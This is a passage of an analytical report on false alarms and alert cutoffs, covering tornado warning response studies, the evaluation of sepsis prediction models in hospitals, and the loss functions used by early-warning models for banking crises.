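Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households in 17 counties within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning between 2008 and 2010 and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews, with a response rate of 11%, and matched each one to the county's official false alarm ratio. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that ratio, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were 39% lower.

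This result is weaker than it looks. The official ratio has one value per county, so the 804 interviews provide only 17 different values to compare. The paper's fit statistics also imply that only about 370 interviews entered the main regression. If answers within a county had a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the estimate would roughly double. The result for taking any action would then be borderline, but the result for sheltering would still hold.

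More seriously, the regression did not include the strength of the storm. Trainor and colleagues averaged each county's false alarm ratio over three years, including the year of the event. A violent tornado that came with a warning would have lowered the ratio and also sent people to their basements, even if the county's earlier record had no effect on how they responded.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no significant link between false alarms and whether people act on tornado alerts. It used four online surveys from 2016, covering 4,162 people in twelve south-eastern states, with quotas to match the population. The surveys asked whether people had acted on a past alert, and the paper compared their answers with their county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years. A ratio ten percentage points higher went with 6% higher odds of acting in one pair of surveys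 (95% interval from 3% lower to 15% higher) and 3% higher odds in the other (from 6% lower to 13% higher). The 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated lies outside both intervals, so a shortage of data does not explain the disagreement.

An effect that levels off at high false alarm ratios would not show up in the south-eastern survey. The average recorded ratio there was about 87%, and 30% of respondents lived in counties where no tornado warning had come true in five years. Some respondents were also recalling alerts from long before, while Trainor and colleagues called people within weeks.

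### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from treating the recorded false alarm ratio and people's impression of it as the same thing. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, less than half the recorded figure, and their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the recorded ratios (about 0.01). In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 65% of people rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of the areas had official ratios above 50%. The recorded ratio predicted what people did, but the perceived ratio did not. If false alarms reduce response by eroding trust, the perceived ratio should matter at least as much as the recorded one, which is another reason to suspect that storm strength explains part of the result.

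Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought the alerts more accurate. Both could be true if people who pay attention to warnings notice more false alarms and more correct alerts, or if people who sheltered remember the times it was unnecessary. Lim and colleagues also cite a survey of Nebraska students that found less sheltering among those who perceived more false alarms. Neither survey can establish whether the impression or the behaviour came first.

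People also disagree about what a false alarm is. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning for something that then did not happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. Another 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing. If a tornado touches down inside the warned area but five miles from a household, the warning is officially a success, but the household may count it as a false alarm because it saw only rain. Another household may treat an official false alarm as a near miss and feel more inclined to shelter next time. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, relief changed the most after a false alarm, followed by gratitude, and anger did not change.

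Two of the studies asked people how they would respond to a future warning but did not check what they later did. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who perceived more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Among Lim and colleagues' respondents, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it.

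Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes lowered trust, as false alarms did. A higher alert cutoff reduces false alarms but increases misses, so it may not raise trust.

*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, an article in the magazine Nautilus, describes a stronger reaction in the town of Carnation, Washington. After repeated alarms, the mayor waited at the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". By contrast, a 1991 analysis by the geographer Earl Baker found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would evacuate again. Television forecasts show when a hurricane turns away, so people know why the warning came to nothing.

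### A laboratory test of a higher cutoff

An experiment can vary the cutoff while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students manage road maintenance over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the right cutoff was 20%. A computer advised some students to salt at a 10% chance of freezing and others at 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. After exclusions, 354 students remained in nine groups, one of which got no advice. LeClerc and Susan Joslyn later published the experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015).

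| Cutoff for advice | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights caught | Trust, advice only (1 to 6) | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 18 of 18 | 2.3 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 16 of 18 | 2.4 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 12 of 18 | 2.7 | $1,033 | $994 |
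| 40% | 15 | 53% | 7 of 18 | 2.6 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students made the worst decisions with the 10% cutoff, so alerts below the cost-based cutoff did harm beyond their direct cost. Raising the cutoff from 20% to 30%, as Roulston and Smith's model recommends for intolerant users, did not significantly change costs, trust or how closely students followed the advice. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It also tested only false alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, with feedback every few seconds.

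### How far to raise the cutoff

The table shows the size of this adjustment for the river town from the start of this report, which issued 50 alerts at 12%, 30 at 40% and 20 at 60%. It gives the town's savings over 1,000 days, minus the cost of protection, if half the town acts on alerts when the false alarm ratio is 70%. In the last column, the share who act rises as the ratio falls, using Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action.

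| Forecasts that bring an alert | False alarm ratio | Savings, response stays at 50% | Response with a cry-wolf effect | Savings with a cry-wolf effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, 40% and 60% | 70% | €1.00 million | 50% | €1.00 million |
| 40% and 60% | 52% | €0.95 million | 59% | €1.12 million |
| 60% only | 40% | €0.50 million | 65% | €0.65 million |

If the cry-wolf effect is real, the town should stop sending the alerts at 12%, which would gain it €120,000, but it would lose €50,000 by doing so if there is no such effect. These alerts save little because 12% is close to the cutoff of 10%, so a slightly better response to the other alerts saves more. The alerts at 40% are worth sending either way.

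The same estimate adds less to the case for the higher tornado cutoff that forecasters adopted in 2012. That change lowered the false alarm ratio from about 75% to 70% in the bell-curve model and was worthwhile only if a miss is less than 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the people under a warning acted on it before the change, Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any action implies that the response rose to 52.5%, which moves the limit from 6 to about 7. Their larger estimate for sheltering implies a response of 56% and a limit of about 10. Lim and colleagues' results leave the limit at 6.

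In Roulston and Smith's terms, these responses correspond to a λ between about 0.14 and 0.33. For an event with a base rate of 10%, this raises a 10% cutoff only to between 11% and 13%. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are "on the fence" to issue the warning.

### Stating the probability or the reason

Roulston and Smith's remedy was to publish probabilities and let users decide whether to act. A forecaster who issues only a yes or no has to assume a cost ratio and a tolerance for false alarms for everyone. People who are told there is a 20% chance also know to expect four in five such alerts to be false alarms.

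In LeClerc's experiment, showing the probability helped more than moving the cutoff. Students with no advice had an expected cost of $1,084 a night, and always following the advice at the 20% cutoff would have cut it to $920. Advice alone achieved about a fifth of that saving, and advice with the probability achieved more than half. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more closely.

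Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the same idea with 240 students who played 100 rounds for real money. In each round, they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. When protection cost 75 tokens, most students without a forecast took the risk, so a forecast that called for protection worked as a warning. After such a forecast, students bought protection in 62% of rounds when they received only advice, 88% when they saw only the probability, and 82% when they had both.

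After allowing for practice, each earlier wrong forecast, whether a false alarm or a miss, still lowered the odds that people would follow the next advice to depart from the usual choice. The odds fell by about 9% for advice alone and 5% for forecasts that included the probability. Including the probability therefore reduces the cry-wolf effect but does not remove it.

Explaining how the alert works helped less than giving the probability. In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them that the advice compared the cost of protection with the average loss. This explanation offset roughly two-fifths of the damage from past errors, compared with two-thirds for the probability, and did not significantly change how often students followed the advice. LeClerc found something similar in an earlier version of the road-salting task, in which the advice to salt was a false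 alarm 60% of the time. Students abandoned the advice after three nights on average, and telling them that it would pay off in the long run made no difference. Both experiments explained the rule behind the advice, and neither tested a reason specific to the event, such as rotation on the radar.

Showing people a probability can make them less likely to act, which matters most when the cutoff is low. In that earlier task, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability without advice salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, apparently because a chance of one in five seemed too small to act on. Adding the advice to the probability removed this disadvantage, and students who had both made fewer errors overall than students who had neither.

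## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals also have a cry-wolf problem, because nurses and doctors can receive false alarms from the same system on every shift. The best-studied hospital alerts warn of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, and missing it is dangerous. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that 7% to 13% of patients with sepsis in four US health systems died in hospital, compared with less than 1% of other patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

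### From a risk score to a pop-up

Many US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, the company that supplies their electronic patient records. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from data such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. At a hospital that Aquino described in the magazine CAP Today, a score of 6% in the emergency department or 8% on a ward triggered a pop-up. The doctor or nurse could open a set of sepsis orders, or record that the symptoms did not fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment had already begun.

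If those scores are calibrated probabilities, the two cutoffs imply that a missed case is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm in the emergency department and 11.5 times as bad on the wards. A false alarm here means giving a bedside assessment, blood tests and perhaps fluids and antibiotics to someone who doesn't have sepsis.

### How many needless work-ups one caught case is worth

Medical researchers often judge such models by decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It gives each way of choosing patients for a work-up a score called net benefit. With n patients and a cutoff of t,

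net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t).

At a cutoff of t, each false alarm counts t/(1 − t) as much as a hit, which is the inverse of the cost ratio. At a cutoff of 10%, nine needless work-ups therefore cancel out one caught case. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cases per 100 patients with no needless work-ups.

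Doctors and patients disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one case of sepsis, so the analyst calculates net benefit over a range of reasonable cutoffs and plots it as a curve. The plot also shows the net benefit of working up every patient, and a line at zero for working up no one. A model is worth using at the cutoffs where its curve is above both.

The number of needless work-ups worth accepting to catch one case of sepsis depends on how much sooner the alert brings treatment. Suppose a tenth of sepsis patients die, an alert brings treatment three hours earlier, and each hour gained cuts the risk of death by a relative 4%. Each caught case then prevents about 0.1 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.012 deaths. A cutoff of 10% is right if a needless work-up does as much harm as a 1 in 750 chance of death. If it does a quarter of that harm, catching one case justifies 36 needless work-ups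 and the cutoff falls to 2.7%. The 4% comes from comparing patients treated earlier with patients treated later, so it may not be the true effect of earlier treatment.

### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known independent test, covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. At a cutoff of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It flagged the other 843, so its verification rate, the share of flagged stays with sepsis, was 12%.

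These counts are enough to calculate net benefit, shown here per 1,000 stays. Each row uses the same alerts with a different exchange rate.

| Cutoff | Needless work-ups one case is worth | Follow the alerts | Work up everyone | Work up no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −6.2 | −98.4 | 0 |

The alerts do better than both working up every patient and working up none only at cutoffs between 5.4%, the sepsis rate among unflagged stays, and 12.1%, the rate among flagged stays. Within that range the gain is modest. At a 10% cutoff, it equals finding 4 cases per 1,000 stays with no needless work-ups, while a perfect model would find 66.

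Even this is generous, because doctors were already treating many of the patients the model flagged. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. If only those count as caught, there were 33 false alarms for each one, and the alerts were worthwhile only for a hospital with a cutoff below 3%. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 40% or so, about 680 patients, had neither an alert nor timely treatment, so the model flagged only about a fifth of the sepsis patients who did not receive timely antibiotics.

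Epic replied that the study's cutoff was too low. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement saying that a cutoff of 6 suited a rapid response team "that wants to cast a wide net", and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. Epic also argued that in live use the model would probably have found the 183 patients whom staff might have missed.

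Users with different costs do need different cutoffs, as Epic says, but 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher cutoff would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The model's main fault was that it ranked patients poorly, which no choice of cutoff can correct. A patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and the 76% or more that Epic claimed in its own documents.

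One reason for the gap is that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic's internal results also showed a higher share of alerts coming true, with 16% at a cutoff of 4% and 50% at a cutoff of 40%, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019).

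### The time window and the unit of counting

A sepsis model's verification rate depends on what counts as a hit. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the first Epic model at two public emergency departments in Houston. At a cutoff of 6, the model produced alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits in 2023.

| What counts as a hit | Hits | Verification rate |
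|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at any time during the hospital visit | 2,253 | 31.4% |
| Sepsis that began after the alert | about 1,127 | 16% |
| Sepsis that began within six hours after the alert | 550 | 7.6% |

In half of the 2,253 visits, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero. Counting those late alerts as hits overstates how often the system gave advance warning. Recall was 41.5% over the whole visit but 14.7% within six hours. The 14.7% figure leaves out flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six-hour window, and including them lowers it to 10%.

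The six-hour rate of 7.6% may be too low. The paper's separate timing analysis puts every alert that came before sepsis within six hours of it, which would make the rate 16%. Both rates are above 6%, so neither is proof that the cutoff was too low for users who accept 16 needless work-ups per case. The low recall and the late alerts are stronger evidence against the model.

The share of alerts that come true also depends on whether the analyst counts patients or alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applying Epic's second model to 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston with a cutoff of 25. The usual method gives each stay one score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was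 the highest score of the whole stay. By this method, 14.5% of flagged stays had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each correct one.

Every hour, they then took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. About 4% of the alerts came true, which means 24 false alarms for each correct one. The per-stay method looks better partly because it doesn't count false alarms that came more than eight hours before a patient's sepsis. Also, patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with it, so most had little time to set off a false alarm.

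Which rate is relevant depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list and staff ignore later ones, they make one decision per stay, and 14.5% is the relevant figure. If each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, 4% is closer to what the nurse experiences. At five minutes a visit, the 24 false alarms for each correct alert take two hours of nursing time.

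The cutoff has to cover the same time period as the forecast. A patient with a 10% chance of sepsis during a long stay may have a 1% chance in the next four hours. If a hospital decides that a 10% chance over the stay justifies one full work-up, then applies that 10% cutoff to the four-hour forecast, the system will hardly ever send an alert. Repeated short-term alerts can use a much lower cutoff if they prompt only a quick bedside check, which is much less of a burden than a full work-up.

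### Moving a cutoff between hospitals

Epic released its second model in 2022. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Its scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits and stays in the four health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score that gave 60% recall at each one.

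| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score giving 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Verification rate per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

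With MetroHealth's cutoff of 35, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, and Michigan's cutoff of 14 would give MetroHealth many more alerts than it needs to catch 60%. The share of alerts that come true doesn't carry over between hospitals either. MetroHealth had the lowest false alarm rate, but its alerts came true less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

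Alerts that catch the same share of sepsis cases at two hospitals can imply different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms. At 60% recall, the alerts at Michigan are better than no alerts only if catching one case is worth at least 6.7 needless work-ups, while at Oregon 2.8 are enough. Wong, Currey and colleagues chose 60% to imitate a sensitive setting, not to reflect how any hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms. If a hospital adopts 60% as its own target, the weight it gives a missed case will depend on how hard sepsis is to predict in its patients, as also happens with F-beta scores.

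The 60% recall figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the study excluded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and it excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% to 20% elsewhere. If they count as misses, recall falls to 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory.

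The model did best where more of the sepsis began before or soon after arrival. Sepsis that develops during a long stay is harder to separate from the patient's other problems. Similarly, the first model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to a study of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

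A single cutoff may not suit even one hospital. Dutta and colleagues ran the second model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. The cutoff that best balanced recall against false alarms was 9 for all patients but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. They chose these cutoffs with Youden's index, which usually means maximising recall minus the false alarm rate. This puts the cutoff where the chance of the event equals the base rate. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of all visits and 10% of emergency admissions, so using the index amounts to treating a miss as 33 times as bad as a false alarm for patients in general and 9 times as bad for emergency admissions, a difference that reflects how common sepsis was in each group rather than how much harm it does.

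A hospital can safely adopt an alert from elsewhere by keeping the probability cutoff and finding the score that matches it locally. It runs the model without showing staff the alerts, groups the recorded scores into bands, and finds the score at which the share of patients who develop sepsis reaches the cutoff. Measures of how well a model ranks patients by risk can't replace this step. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, yet a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would appear to have a 4% risk and might go without a needed biopsy.

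### What counts as sepsis

The local check also depends on how the hospital defines a case. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions on the same 198,494 visits and stays. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals use SEP-1 to report their quality of care to the government. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

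| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | Chance that a case outscores a non-case | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 89% | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 94% | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 85% | 5.9% |

The score cutoffs may differ between rows, so the last column is only a rough comparison. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts came true more often under Sepsis-3 because that definition counts more than twice as many cases. Dutta and colleagues found that the model gave a net benefit only at low cutoffs and that its verification rate never passed 50%, however high they set the cutoff.

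Records-based definitions of sepsis also depend on doctors' decisions. The version of Sepsis-3 in the four-system study identifies infection by a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats can never count as a miss. Once alerts are live, a false one may lead a doctor to order both, and if the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the alert will be recorded as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures, though the recorded sepsis rate did not change after the new model replaced the old one. The silent tests in Massachusetts avoid this second problem, but they still can't count untreated patients as misses.

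### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive too many alerts may start to dismiss them, which is called alert fatigue. Like lost trust in tornado warnings, alert fatigue makes the best cutoff higher. Redundant alerts could also cause it. Ostermayer and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert gives a doctor no information if the doctor is already treating the sepsis.

The studies of Epic's models measured how many alerts staff would receive, but not whether staff ignored more of them as false alarms accumulated. They therefore show that the conditions for alert fatigue exist, but not how much it reduces staff's response to alerts.

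Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found far fewer alerts, though most were still false. In the Boston data, eight hours of muting made the alerts worse at picking out the right moment. In the hourly analysis, a case outscored a non-case 62% of the time without muting and 53% with it, which is hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that patients who will develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that is counted as false, and that muting then hides the later alerts that would have been correct. It might be safer to allow a new alert during the muted period if the score rises sharply, but neither study tested this.

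Hospitals could also give different staff different cutoffs, as Epic suggested. A dedicated team could check patients at a low score, while the treating doctor would see an alert only at a high one. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a hospital alert that called the rapid response team automatically. Mortality was lower with the automatic calls, and the team responded to more patients. However, the alert warned of any deterioration, not only sepsis, and the study was not a randomised trial.

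### Whether patients gain

The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert used a simple rule instead of a machine-learning model, and appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the nurse and doctor had to acknowledge it.

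The researchers randomly assigned 45 wards to nine groups, which switched on the alerts one after another. Until a ward switched on its alerts, the same rule ran in the background without notifying staff, so the researchers could compare patients who would have triggered an alert with patients who did.

HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that 14.6% of patients on wards with live alerts had an alert. Most of these alerts were probably false. Even if sepsis was as common there as in the 2021 Michigan study, and the rule caught every case, fewer than half of the patients with alerts would have had sepsis.

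After adjustment for ward and time period, patients on wards with live alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% interval from 7% to 23%). Critical Care Reviews puts the adjusted benefit at one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. That comes to about 143 deaths prevented among the 29,442 patients on those wards, or one for every 30 patients who triggered an alert. Preventing one death is worth alerting staff about 30 patients, even if most of them didn't have sepsis.

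But the unadjusted death rates were almost equal, at 3.2% with live alerts and 3.1% without, so the benefit depends entirely on the adjustment. Wards with live alerts were more common later in the trial, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of their patients arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of patients on the other wards. Deaths in that group would probably have been higher without the alerts, so a real benefit is plausible. A slightly wrong model of how risk changed over those months could also produce an apparent benefit.

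The alerts may have done harm too. Patients on the live wards had 30% higher odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment. If the alerts caused these differences, they led to about 43 extra infections and 210 extra patients on kidney treatment. But new drug-resistant infections were less common.

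The system required both a nurse and a doctor to acknowledge each live alert, but nurses did so for about 73% of patients and doctors for 72%. Doctors ordered fluids within 12 hours for 14.4% of alerted patients on live wards, compared with 6.8% of patients whose alerts stayed hidden. The alerts therefore led to more fluid orders, though not for most patients.

Evidence for the machine-learning alerts is weaker. Dutta and colleagues found one study suggesting that an Epic sepsis model improved survival. The odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital turned on the alerts, but the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If alerts make staff look harder for sepsis, staff will record more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if treatment does not improve.

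The same doubt affects other comparisons of death rates among recorded cases. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner after two children's emergency departments began using an alert. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to about 5% of cases, which could be chance, and the share of visits recorded as sepsis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%.

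Two more hopeful results also come from evaluations that were not randomised trials. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports that COMPOSER, an alert at UC San Diego, was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths among sepsis patients. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative fall in deaths among patients flagged by an alert in London hospitals, who were also 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour.

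None of these evaluations compared two cutoffs, so they can't show whether a hospital should alert more or less often. A trial with SCREEN's design could, if some wards showed alerts at a low score and others only at a high one, while the system recorded the hidden alerts on both. The difference in deaths and in harm from treatment would then show the value of the extra alerts.

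## Early-warning models for banking crises

A country may go decades without a banking crisis, whereas a hospital can test a sepsis alert on thousands of cases a year. Economists who build warning models for banking crises therefore have to pool data from many countries and years. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) uses data from 33 countries between 1986 and 2015, with 69 crises in 990 country-years, or 7%. Those 69 crises provide less evidence than their number suggests, because crises come in waves, as in 2008, when one shock hit many countries at once.

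Regulators and central banks use these models. A regulator can make banks hold more capital during a boom, and a central bank can raise interest rates. Either step makes credit scarcer, so acting on a false alarm may slow the economy needlessly. Both also take time to work, so a warning helps only if it comes well before the crisis. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, advises national authorities to look first at the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private credit, as a share of national income, has risen above its long-run trend.

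Researchers try to predict the run-up to a crisis, often the six quarters before it. Each of those quarters counts as an event, and a signal (the field's word for an alert) in any of them counts as a hit. One crisis can produce six hits or six misses, so a dataset with hundreds of events may contain only a few dozen crises.

### Why the noise-to-signal ratio misses crises

In the late 1990s Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart made popular a simple method called the signalling approach. It follows one indicator, such as credit growth, and signals whenever the indicator passes a cutoff. They and their followers judged indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio,

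noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate / recall.

An indicator that signals at random has a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, and lower is better. The ratio leaves out the cost of a miss. Dividing the overall odds of a crisis by the ratio gives the odds of a crisis after a signal, so the cutoff with the lowest ratio always has the highest verification rate. With sound forecasts, this is the highest cutoff that still produces any signals.

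For the invented forecasting team with 43 events in 1,000 cases, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.21 at a cutoff of 3%, 0.10 at 10%, 0.04 at 30% and 0.005 at 50%. Minimising the ratio would therefore select the 50% cutoff, which misses 34 of the 43 events and has the highest total cost of the four.

Real indicators behave the same way. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 indicators on 18 rich countries. They predicted booms in share and property prices because these are more common than banking crises. A boom counted as costly if growth over the next three years was at least three percentage points below the economy's potential, and 24 such booms occurred in the test period, 1979 to 2002.

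An indicator based on unexpected growth in the world's money supply signalled in 9% of the quarters before a costly boom and in 1% of the others. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a ratio of about 0.11, where lower is better. The global credit gap signalled in 82% and 32% of these quarters, for a ratio of 0.39. By this measure the money indicator is more than three times as good, although it missed 91% of the quarters before a costly boom. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, cite earlier studies that found the same fault in the measure, a high share of missed crises when crises are rare.

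### Loss functions and usefulness

Alessi and Detken replaced the ratio with a loss function that includes the policymaker's preferences. With θ as the weight on misses, between 0 and 1,

loss = θ × (1 − recall) + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate.

A policymaker who ignores the indicator can either never signal, for a loss of θ, or always signal, for a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if it beats the better of the two:

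usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss.

The global credit gap has a recall of 82% and a false alarm rate of 32%, so equal weights give a loss of 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25. Ignoring the indicator would give a loss of 0.5, so its usefulness is 0.25. The same signals are much less useful to someone who weights one type of error much more heavily than the other.

| Weight on misses (θ) | Loss with the credit gap | Loss from ignoring it | Usefulness |
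|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

Adjusting the cutoff to match the preference between missed warnings and false alarms helps only a little. With a weight (θ) of 0.8 on missed warnings, the best of the 89 indicators caught 99% of the quarters before a costly boom, but it also signalled in 63% of other quarters, and its usefulness was 0.07.

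Alessi and Detken thought most central bankers have a θ below 0.5. A central bank that misses a boom can still cut interest rates and lend freely after the bust, whereas one that acts on a false alarm faces public anger for curbing growth. But θ applies to error rates, not to individual errors. If pre-crisis quarters are 20% of the total, each missed quarter moves the miss rate four times as much as each false alarm moves the false alarm rate. A θ of 0.5 therefore makes a missed quarter 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a θ of 0.4 makes it 2.7 times as bad, so a central banker with a θ below 0.5 can still mind each missed quarter more than each false alarm.

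Setting θ to 0.5 is equivalent to using Youden's index, as in the sepsis studies, so the best cutoff is the base rate. If the share of pre-crisis quarters rises from 19% to 36%, the cutoff rises with it, and the regulator needs a higher predicted probability to raise an alert even though pre-crisis quarters are more common.

Peter Sarlin proposed a version in 2013 that weights the errors themselves. With μ as the weight on each miss, N as the number of quarters and P as the share of them that are pre-crisis,

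loss = (μ × misses + (1 − μ) × false alarms) / N

usefulness = min(μP, (1 − μ)(1 − P)) − loss.

Relative usefulness is the usefulness divided by the first term, and it is 100% for a perfect model. The invented team weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, so μ is 0.9. Its 13 misses and 70 false alarms give a loss of (0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 70)/1,000, or 0.019. Never alerting would give a loss of 0.039, so the team's relative usefulness is 52%. Because the loss function weights a miss by μ and a false alarm by 1 − μ, the cost-based cutoff is 1 − μ, here 10%, whatever the base rate.

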